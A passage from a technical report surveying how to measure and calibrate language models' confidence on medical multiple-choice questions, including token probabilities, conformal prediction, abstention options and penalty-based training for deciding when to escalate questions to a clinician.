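Token probabilities have other limits. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose APIs did not provide these probabilities at the time. They also expect models that reason before answering to be harder to assess. The reasoning has usually settled the choice before such a model writes its answer letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 1 even if a second attempt would have given a different answer.

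Long answers cause a similar problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) had ten open models write out answers, each including a letter, to 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. The average probability of an answer's tokens was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Most of the tokens are ordinary words, so the probability of the letter probably has little effect on the average.

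#### Near-zero entropy in small models

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, September 2026) suggests that token entropy may not work at all in very small models. Mudgal tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on general questions about reading, science and common sense. In 32 of 35 combinations of model and question set, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits and was as low for wrong answers as for right ones, so a threshold on entropy cannot separate them.

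Asking the same question repeatedly did reveal some uncertainty. In one case a model answered D with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability of 0.999, three of five samples would give other letters only about once in 100 million times. The entropy was probably not measured at the step where the model settled on an answer.

Mudgal's experiment was also small, with 20 to 50 questions per combination. One model scored 0% on a test with two options, where guessing gives 50%, so the software may often have failed to find the answer in the model's output. In Bentegeac and colleagues' larger medical study, even the smallest model's token probability had an AUROC of 0.71 in English, though this fell to 0.56 on questions from mainland China. Mudgal's result is a good reason to test token entropy on a small model before using it, but it does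 not show that the signal fails on medical questions.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a model can give different answers to the same question. If ten attempts at the thyroid question give A five times, B four times and D once, the confidence score for A is 0.5. A related measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy across groups of answers that mean the same thing, which is 1.36 bits here.

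When a model writes only a letter, sampling is a slow way to estimate the answer-token probability. Sampling adds information when the model reasons first, because each attempt can reason differently and reach a different option. In Testoni and Calixto's comparison, semantic entropy from ten samples was the strongest signal overall. For two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, its AUROC was 0.84 and 0.86, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for average token probability.

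The advantage of agreement between repeated answers over stated confidence depends on the model. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, asked four models about 94 cases with images, 20 times each. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of matching answers had an AUROC of 0.79, while the confidence stated on the first attempt had 0.53. The corresponding figures were 0.74 and 0.72 for GPT-5, and 0.67 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few cases, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1, so only Gemini's difference is clear.

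Han and colleagues also combined the two signals by multiplying each option's share of the samples by its average stated confidence. This raised the AUROC to 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5. However, 20 attempts cost 20 times as much as one, and voting among them improved accuracy significantly only for Claude.

Agreement is misleading when a model is consistently wrong, as the small models in Saketos and colleagues' experiments often were. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) explains that this is a particular risk on MedMCQA, which tests many narrow facts. A model that doesn't know the relevant fact can reach a wrong answer without contradicting itself, and a consistency check then gives that answer a high score.

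The number of samples also limits how fine the score can be. With 20 samples, it moves in steps of 0.05, so any threshold above 0.95 requires all 20 to match. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* uses 41 samples to decide when to withhold an answer, which still gives steps of more than 0.02.

Testoni and Calixto tested an alternative to semantic entropy for models that show their reasoning, which needs only one attempt per question. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of the word "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a regression on 40% of the medical questions to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. On the remaining questions, the AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. These values were lower than those for semantic entropy, but the regression's scores were better calibrated.

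### Stated confidence

The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask it for a number expressing its confidence. For models released up to 2024, the results on medical questions were poor. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. Each question appeared in its original wording and two paraphrases, for 1,965 items in all. The models had to divide 100% among the four answer options.

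The models' average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap, at 5.9 percentage points, followed by GPT-4o at 5.4. Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong. Individual scores varied so much that GPT-4o's gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.60, assuming the scores are normally distributed. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 63%, below its accuracy of 74%.

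Across the 12 models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.40). *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in five open models. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was −0.56 on Arabic exam questions and −0.50 on their machine translations into English. If the pattern held from question to question within one model, a cascade would do better to escalate the most confident answers. If it held only across models, weaker models would be reporting more confidence, as Omar and colleagues found. Scores then shouldn't be compared between models, but one model's scores could still be useful.

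Newer models judge their chance of being right more accurately, especially those that reason before answering. On general question sets, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right of 0.94 for five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models.

Medical results point the same way. Earlier researchers had used a question set called MetaMedQA to argue that language models lack the awareness of their own knowledge, or metacognition, that medicine requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) revisits the argument with 1,373 of its questions and two OpenAI models:

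| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as GPT-4's token probabilities did in Bentegeac and colleagues' study, although the questions were different. Stated confidence can now be useful for medical questions, but it remains weak in small models, which usually come first in a cascade.

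A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well calibrated its confidence scores are. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions and then asked each to rate its confidence in its answers. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with a calibration error of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate, at 90.4%, but overconfident, with an error of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest error, 0.060, with 88.6% accuracy.

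Changing the prompt does not reliably improve calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found no prompting strategy that consistently improved it in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tahermazandarani and colleagues modified 500 MedMCQA questions to warn that clinical details might be missing. The warnings hardly changed accuracy. GPT-5 stayed slightly underconfident, while GPT-4o stayed overconfident.

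### Asking a model to check the answer

The fifth signal takes two steps. After a model has answered, the system shows the question and the answer to a model and asks whether the answer is correct. It then reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

> confidence score = p(YES) ÷ (p(YES) + p(NO))

If the checker gives YES a probability of 0.54 and NO 0.18, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75, and the remaining 0.28 went to other tokens. The method reduces checking an answer of any length to a choice between two tokens. The checker can be a different model from the one that answered, so an open model can score a closed model's answer.

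*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, called this method P(True) and reported encouraging calibration across a range of tasks. Zellinger and Thomson's cascades, discussed earlier, used the same kind of score.

A model may spread its probability over several spellings of the same reply, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the variants, such as those with capital letters or a leading space. On a set of school science questions, this check had about half the calibration error of average token probability in Microsoft's Phi-2 (0.06 to 0.08, against 0.13), but more than twice the error in a small Qwen model (0.27 against 0.12).

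*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models consistently assigned higher confidence to an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. A cascade might therefore get a more useful confidence score by presenting the answer as someone else's. The paper used general questions, so anyone building a medical cascade would have to test both versions on medical ones.

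### Differences between specialties

A score that works well on average can still be unreliable in one specialty. In Boie and colleagues' study, the average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would show an error of at least about 0.02 by chance, but that is too little to explain the gap of 0.10 between the two specialties.

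Testoni and Calixto also found differences between kinds of question. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained further on medical text, was the most accurate of their ten models on questions about procedures and operations, at 71.5%, but its semantic entropy had worse calibration and discrimination there than on any other kind of question. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B was right on only 51% of questions in obstetrics and gynaecology, but its AUROC was best in that specialty, so a cascade could have used its semantic entropy to identify fairly well which questions to pass on.

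A model can be overconfident only on cases involving a particular pair of diagnoses. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most groups of cases, with a stated confidence of 75% to 85%. In one group, where signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its stated confidence still averaged 73%. Nine trials are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate how an average over all cases could hide this kind of error.

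### Recalibration on a small labelled set

A designer can correct miscalibrated scores with a few hundred questions whose answers are known. One common method is logistic regression, which in this use is also called Platt scaling. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the labelled questions, and the designer records each raw score s and whether the answer was right.
2. Software converts each score to log-odds, z = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), which spreads out scores close to 1.
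3. It finds the two numbers a and b that make the recorded pattern of right and wrong answers most probable under the formula below.
4. The cascade applies the formula to every new score.

> recalibrated score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

Suppose the large model is overconfident and the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.2. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.89, and the thyroid question's 0.74 becomes 0.58. If an error costs $1,000, a consultation costs $50 and the clinician is right 90% of the time, the value of escalating that question rises from $110 to $270. The threshold of 0.85 now corresponds to a raw score of 0.98.

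If a is positive, recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Recalibration therefore cannot help a cascade that always escalates a fixed number of its lowest-scoring questions.

The labelled questions have to be separate from the data used to train the model, as *Machine learning-based predictive model for prevention of metabolic syndrome* notes. They should also resemble the questions the cascade will receive. A set of a few hundred questions may contain few errors. If the model is right on 90% of 200 questions, the fit depends heavily on the 20 it gets wrong.

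Logistic regression's S-shaped curve does not suit every model. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, language models predicted outcomes for patients with sepsis, gastric cancer or leukaemia, and their raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Platt scaling compressed these into a narrow band, which in a cascade would put nearly all questions on the same side of the threshold. Isotonic and beta calibration, which are more flexible, gave more useful predictions.

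### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A cascade can then return the answer when the set holds one option and escalate the question when it holds more. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023) applies the method to questions like those in MedQA. For a target of 90%, the steps are:

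1. The designer collects a calibration set, here 99 questions with known answers.
2. For each question, software calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If the model gave it 0.80, the score is 0.20. High scores mean that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.70.
4. For a new question, it keeps every option whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

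On the thyroid question, the set includes methimazole (0.48) and propranolol (0.40) but not the other two options, so the question goes to a clinician. If the model had given methimazole a probability of 0.90, the set would have contained only that wrong answer. The set is empty when all four probabilities are below 0.30, and those questions should also go to a clinician.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest original score. When it is no higher, the set contains the right option. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

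Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right option "coverage". This report uses "hit rate" below to avoid confusion with the share of questions answered without a clinician.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The ranking argument applies to a question drawn at random, so the guaranteed hit rate is an average over all questions. If 80% of questions are about common diseases and their sets have a hit rate of 95%, the rate for rare diseases can be as low as 70% and the average will still be 90%. A patient with a rare disease cannot learn from the method which group their question belongs to.

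The argument also fails if the new questions come from a different population. If a hospital calibrates on exam questions and then uses the system for its own patients, it has no reason to expect that a new score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. The same problem can arise when a hospital opens a new department.

A cascade returns an answer only when the prediction set holds one option, and the error rate on those answers can be higher than the error rate across all sets. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sets hold one option and 300 hold two. If 90% of the sets contain the right answer, 100 do not, and all 100 could be among the 700. The error rate on returned answers would then be about 14%, even though the guarantee had held.

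In *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to use repeated samples instead of token probabilities. They report that it met its target error rates on MedQA and MedMCQA with four models. Testoni and Calixto used a similar version with 20 samples per question and a 90% target, and looked at six common specialties separately.

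| Model | Overall hit rate | Lowest specialty | Highest specialty | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 1.08 |

Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B met the target overall but missed it in three of the six specialties, with the lowest rate in infectious diseases. With 145 questions per specialty, chance can easily shift a rate by two or three points, so a shortfall in any one specialty is weak evidence that the true rate is below the target.

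Llama 3.1 70B's overall rate is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than four points below the target over 870 questions. Testoni and Calixto attribute the shortfall to overconfidence and to poor generalisation from the calibration questions to the test questions. The model's small sets would make the problem worse in a cascade, because with an average of 1.08 options, at least nine questions in ten would probably never reach a clinician.

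### What miscalibration does to a high threshold

High stakes often push the threshold into the top few points of the scale, where raw scores bunch together. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested recent models on non-medical questions that required them to find evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried in other material, 72% of wrong answers across models from six companies had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

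Suppose the first model in a medical cascade behaved like GPT-5.6-sol, an error cost $10,000 and a consultation cost $50. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, the threshold for accepting the model's answer is 0.895, and nearly every answer passes, including the 18% or so that are wrong. If the clinician is always right, the threshold is 0.995, nearly every answer fails, and the model contributes almost nothing. Because the model's scores hardly vary, a small change in the threshold can switch the cascade from accepting nearly every answer to rejecting nearly every answer.

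Underconfidence is also expensive when the clinician can be wrong. In the Alzheimer's study, the model reported 75% to 85% confidence on groups of cases that it always got right. A threshold of 0.895 would escalate all of those cases. A clinician who is right 90% of the time would replace one in ten of the model's right answers with a wrong one, at an average cost of $1,050 per question, including the fee.

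Recalibration can correct both faults, but it takes much more labelled data as the target accuracy rises. To be 95% sure that answers above a cut-off are right at least 89.5% of the time, a designer needs 28 correct answers in a row above that cut-off. For 99.5%, the designer needs 598. Getting the same assurance of 99.5% accuracy separately for each of the 20 specialties in Boie and colleagues' study would take nearly 12,000 labelled answers above the cut-off, all of them right.

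## Whether models decline to answer on their own

With a confidence threshold, software outside the model decides whether to return the model's answer. The alternative is to add an option such as "I abstain" to the question and let the model pick it. In the thyroid example, this would be a fifth option, E, and the cascade would escalate the question whenever the model picked E.

An abstain option is simpler to set up than an external threshold on a confidence score. It needs no token probabilities, repeated samples or recalibration, and a model could in principle abstain for reasons that a score misses, such as a contradiction in the patient's history. But the designer has less control over when the model abstains. If the cost of an error rises from $333 to $10,000, a designer using an external threshold can adjust it by changing one number. With an abstain option, the threshold comes from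 the model's training, and the designer can move it only by rewording the prompt or training the model further.

### Adding an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a benchmark called MedAbstain from 1,007 MedQA questions and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a private bank of clinical questions. Each question has four variants:

- the original question
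- the original with an abstain option in a random position
- the question with one key fact removed
- the question with the fact removed and the abstain option added

To remove a fact, GPT-4.1 mini listed the facts in the question, chose the one whose absence would most obscure the known answer, and rewrote the question without it. Machcha and colleagues recorded how often each model abstained and measured its uncertainty by the average size of its prediction sets, using conformal prediction with a 90% target. The table gives their MedQA results for six models that answered directly, without worked examples.

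| Model | Accuracy, original | Set size, original | Set size, option added | Set size, fact removed | Set size, both | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 2.54 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 3.72 | 0% | 0% |
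| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 38% | 49% |

The four OpenAI models in the study never abstained on either question set, even when a key fact was missing. In the conditions shown here, only models from Alibaba's Qwen family abstained on more than a tenth of the questions. The zero abstention rates may not be entirely reliable, because GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell from 54% to 41% when the abstain option appeared, which is hard to explain if the model never chose it.

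For the four most accurate models in the table, removing a fact raised uncertainty more than offering the option did, although Machcha and colleagues conclude that the option had by far the larger effect. GPT-4.1's average set grew by 0.11 with the option and by 0.71 with the missing fact. Some of the increase from the option is arithmetic. To include the right answer 90% of the time, a model that guesses blindly needs an average of 4.5 options out of five, or 5.4 out of six, so a sixth option adds 0.9 to the set even if nothing else changes. The average set for Qwen2.5 0.5B, which was not far from guessing at 29% accuracy, grew from 4.38 to 5.32 when the option was added.

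Whether the abstentions replace right or wrong answers matters more for a cascade. Without the option to abstain, Qwen2.5 7B got 54% of the questions right. With it, the model got 38% right and 24% wrong, and abstained on the other 38%. On balance, abstentions replaced right answers on about 16% of the questions and wrong answers on about 22%. Abstaining at random would have replaced right answers on about 21% and wrong answers on about 17%, so the model did only a little better than chance.

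The prompt included a statement that only one option was correct and an instruction to make a "best effort" to select it, which probably discouraged abstention. Adding four solved examples, none of which had abstention as the answer, lowered Qwen2.5 14B's abstention rate on complete questions from 13% to 9%. On questions with a missing fact, where some of the examples did have abstention as the answer, the rate rose from 21% to 30%. A designer who relies on an abstain option would need to retest it after every change to the prompt.

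Human annotators also judged 49 of the questions with a missing fact. They thought a clinician would hold off on answering 38 of them, for example by asking for more information or ordering a test. The Qwen models abstained on only five of these 38 (13%) and on two of the other 11. Five of their seven abstentions (71%) were therefore appropriate, compared with an expected 78% if they had abstained on questions at random. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the models did better than chance.

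### Taking away the right answer

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, tested models on medical questions where abstaining was the only right choice. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the correct option from existing questions and adds "I abstain". The prompt presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when they could not see the question.

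A model that picks a wrong option after reading a full case may have made a medical mistake. Hiding the question rules out that explanation, because medical knowledge can no longer settle the answer. A person who understood the instructions would abstain when the question is hidden. The models' failure to abstain suggests that they habitually pick an option from any list, whether or not they have grounds for choosing it.

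Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 17 models in *CLEAR*. They took 1,200 questions each from MedQA, MedMCQA and JAMA Clinical Challenges, a medical journal's series of questions about what to do next in difficult real cases. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, answered 400 from each set. The researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and counted how often each model chose the replacement.

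On the JAMA cases, with three wrong options remaining, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25%, "I need assistance" 20%, and a wrong option the rest of the time. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time. Several open models, including all four versions of Google's Gemma 3, chose it less often than random guessing would.

"I need assistance" is the closest of these replies to escalation, and on average the models chose it least. Even when the only alternative was a single wrong option, they chose it 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little, raising the average rate of choosing "None of the above" by 8.5 percentage points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases.

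Guo and colleagues also gave models both "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options. They instructed models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every option and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to decide. On MedQA, the models chose "I don't know" 9% of the time on average and a wrong option 52% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" on fewer than 1% of the questions in each set.

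Adding an "I don't know" option also changed how often models chose the other answers, but in no consistent direction. It raised GPT-5.2's rate of wrong choices by three points on the JAMA cases and lowered it by two on MedQA. When the model reasoned first, the rate fell by six points on the JAMA cases and rose by seven on MedQA. With 400 questions in each set, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

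Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as the gap between a model's accuracy when the right answer is present and its abstention rate when it is absent. They report that this gap grows with model size and treat this as a sign that larger models are less cautious. But the gap also grows whenever a model becomes more accurate. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time and abstains 25% of the time, so its humility deficit is zero. The paper's discussion also describes GPT-5.2 as the model that abstained least, but in the paper's results it abstained more than GPT-4o and several open models.

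### Unanswerable questions and hard ones

A cascade for exam questions needs a model to abstain on answerable questions that it would get wrong. MedQAbstain tests a different skill, which is noticing that the right answer is missing. A model could score perfectly on the benchmark and still return all its wrong answers to answerable questions, so it would be useless for deciding what to escalate. A model could also fail the benchmark but be ideal for the cascade if it abstained on exactly the answerable questions it would get wrong and chose the nearest option whenever the right one was missing.

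"None of the above" is hardly abstention, because it is the correct answer to the altered question and a model can choose it with complete confidence. "I don't know" is less clearly right, since ruling out all three options takes some knowledge. This difference in meaning may partly explain why GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less often.

Almost every exam question in a model's training data has a correct option, so it makes sense to choose the least bad one. Removing the right answer also breaks this pattern. In clinical use, the right answer may not be among the options. If a doctor asks which of three drugs to prescribe and the patient needs a fourth, a good system would point that out. The results of these tests are therefore more worrying for clinical use than for exam questions.

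GPT-4.1 correctly answered 69% of the MedAbstain questions that were missing a fact, compared with 82% of the complete questions. The remaining facts may have been enough, or the model may have seen the original questions in training. Whether the model should abstain when it has a 69% chance of being right depends on the stakes. If a clinician could obtain the missing fact for a total fee of $50 and would then be right 90% of the time, the model should answer if an error costs $200 and escalate if it costs $1,000. A benchmark that counts every such answer as a failure to abstain therefore relies on an unstated assumption about the cost of an error.

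### Missing information and missing competence

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), examines research on abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. In a medical cascade, the query may lack a fact that anyone would need to answer it, or the model may lack knowledge that a clinician has. An abstention looks the same in both cases, but the next step should be different.

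Suppose the thyroid question left out the scan. The symptoms would then fit both an inflamed gland and an overactive one, which call for different drugs. Without the scan, a clinician might be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the model. If an error costs $1,000, that advantage is worth $50, which barely covers the consultation fee. But if the scan result is already in the patient's record, and retrieving it costs $5 and raises the model's accuracy to 90%, asking for it is worth $395 after the retrieval cost.

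If the question includes the scan but the model cannot interpret low iodine uptake, more facts about the patient will probably not help, and the model should pass the question to someone who can. A cascade that always requests more information would needlessly delay the patient's treatment.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can choose between these steps. They took 50 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, covering 49 conditions, and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each, which gave 200 states. In each state, a model could give a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask for one more fact, or "defer" (escalate to a clinician). They did not tell the model how much evidence was missing. If the model asked, it chose one question from a list of the remaining facts, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to diagnose or escalate.

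The three models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. At least two of them chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. With all the evidence available, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients. Gemini gave a diagnosis for 92% of patients once it had at least three quarters of the evidence. Qwen asked for another fact in 80% of states at the lowest level of evidence, and in 50% when no facts were left to request. GPT escalated more often than Gemini. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, because Yang and Wu switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models on their providers' defaults.

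Qwen was not clearly better than chance at choosing what to ask. In the 105 states where it asked and a fact was available, Yang and Wu compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after its chosen fact and 57% after a random one, but those diagnoses were right 65% of the time with the chosen fact and 67% with the random one. The chosen facts may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate, although even the difference in how often it gave one could be due to chance.

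Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 states with only two actions, diagnosing or abstaining. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Final outcome | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The third action prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses. Only one of these became a right diagnosis, and the other 13 ended in escalation. It also eliminated 43 of the 105 right diagnoses, but 15 of the 63 abstentions became right diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses fell by only two overall because at least 12 states that had not produced one before now did. Qwen's accuracy in the states where it made a diagnosis fell from 77% to 72%.

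If a clinician takes every case without a diagnosis, the three-action system avoids two errors but requires 29 more consultations. If the clinician is always right and each consultation costs $50, the extra consultations are worthwhile only if an error costs more than $725. If the clinician is wrong 10% of the time, the 29 consultations produce about three errors, so they are never worthwhile. The reduction of two errors is also too small to distinguish from chance.

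This does not show that asking is generally a bad idea, because Qwen could ask only once and probably lost many diagnoses by requesting facts when none remained. A working system could detect when no facts remain and require a diagnosis or an escalation. DDXPlus also does not label whether asking, diagnosing or escalating was the best action, so the study can count wrong diagnoses but not unnecessary escalations.

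### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Most exams and benchmarks give a wrong answer and a blank the same score of zero, so guessing never loses marks. A different scoring rule makes abstaining worthwhile below any chosen level of confidence, t:

- A right answer earns 1 point.
- Abstaining earns 0.
- A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

A model that is right with probability p can expect this score for answering:

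> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is above t. A wrong answer loses one point if t is 0.5, nine if t is 0.9, and 99 if t is 0.99. This is Chow's rule expressed as an exam score, and it can be stated in a prompt in one sentence.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether models respond to such a rule. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were given the 1,273 MedQA test questions with a fifth option, "I don't know". The prompt stated the scores and asked for the answer with the highest expected reward. A wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, which corresponds to values of t from 0.5 to 0.99. In a further condition, the prompt did not mention a penalty.

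None of the models abstained on any question in any condition, across about 70,000 answers. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36% and hardly changed with the penalty. Even a model that is wrong only 6% of the time would average −0.56 points per question with a penalty of 25 and −5.06 with a penalty of 100, whereas it would score zero by abstaining on every question.

The models did sometimes abstain elsewhere. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time without a stated penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 2% to 11%. On one school maths problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-Chat's reasoning included statements that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but its final answer was an incorrect number.

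All 11 models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may respond better to the penalty. Confidence scores became more accurate over that period, as GPT-5.5's results on MetaMedQA show. But a model that states its confidence accurately does not necessarily act on it, so a designer would have to test whether its abstentions change with the penalty. Until they do, software can ask the model for its confidence and apply t to the answer.

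The right penalty also depends on the clinician's accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 100 as an example for medical diagnosis, which sets t at 0.99. That could suit a cascade with an almost perfect clinician, but if the clinician is right 90% of the time, the penalty should be at most nine, because t should not exceed the clinician's accuracy.

### Training models to hesitate

Both groups that looked for a cause of this behaviour point to training. Guo and colleagues blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate as helpful and can encourage a model to go along with whatever a prompt asks. Mohamadi and colleagues focus on a later stage, in which the model attempts problems with known answers and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know".

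Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the penalty scores as the training reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 25,600 MedMCQA questions, each copy with a different penalty, then tested them on MedQA, whose questions are much longer.

| Penalty in training | Matching t | MedQA questions answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Accuracy on answered questions |
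|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75.6% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 26.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

Unlike prompting, penalty training made the model abstain more often as the penalty increased. Before training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 slightly lowered its abstention rate on MedMCQA, from 6.6% to 5.9%. After training, each increase in the penalty produced more abstentions and more accurate answers. Every copy in the table that trained with a penalty was right more often than its t required, on a question set it had not trained on.

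However, with a penalty of 5, the model answered only about 71 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, which would leave nearly all of them to a clinician. The copy trained without a penalty answered about half of all the questions correctly, so the penalty also eliminated most of the correct answers. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on more than 99% of questions. This was a very small model, and a stronger one would presumably answer far more at the same penalty.

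The abstentions also matched the model's mistakes only loosely. On the 292 MedQA questions where the copy trained with a penalty of 1 usually abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the copy trained without a penalty got 36% right, compared with 52.5% overall. The gap was much wider in the same check on MATH with a larger model, at 34% compared with 88.5% overall. One possible reason is that a model working through a maths problem can notice a contradiction or a dead end, but may have no such sign that it has misremembered a medical fact.

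A model trained to abstain may do so for reasons other than doubt about its answer. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles and found that 59% referred to time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and only 23% to the problem being too hard. The copy of the model trained without a penalty always solved one of the puzzles, but the copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on it 72% of the time. In a medical cascade, a model that tends to give up on long problems could send clinicians the longest case histories regardless of their difficulty.

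Reinforced Hesitation had an advantage over an external threshold in one comparison. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to state a calibrated confidence and applied the threshold t to it. The two methods did equally well when there was no penalty for errors, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher whenever there was one. The researchers did not report the same comparison for medical questions, where Reinforced Hesitation was less selective in abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

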